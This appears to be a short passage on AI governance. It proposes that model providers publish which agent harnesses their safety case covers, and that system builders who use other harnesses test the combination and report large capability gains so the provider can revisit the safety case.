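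Responsibility could workably be divided according to what each party can find out. The model's provider would test with strong recovery code and publish which kinds of harness its safety case covers. Anyone who builds a system with a harness outside that range would test the combination and report any large gain to the provider. The provider would then have to reconsider the safety case for everyone, because another customer or an attacker could combine the same parts.
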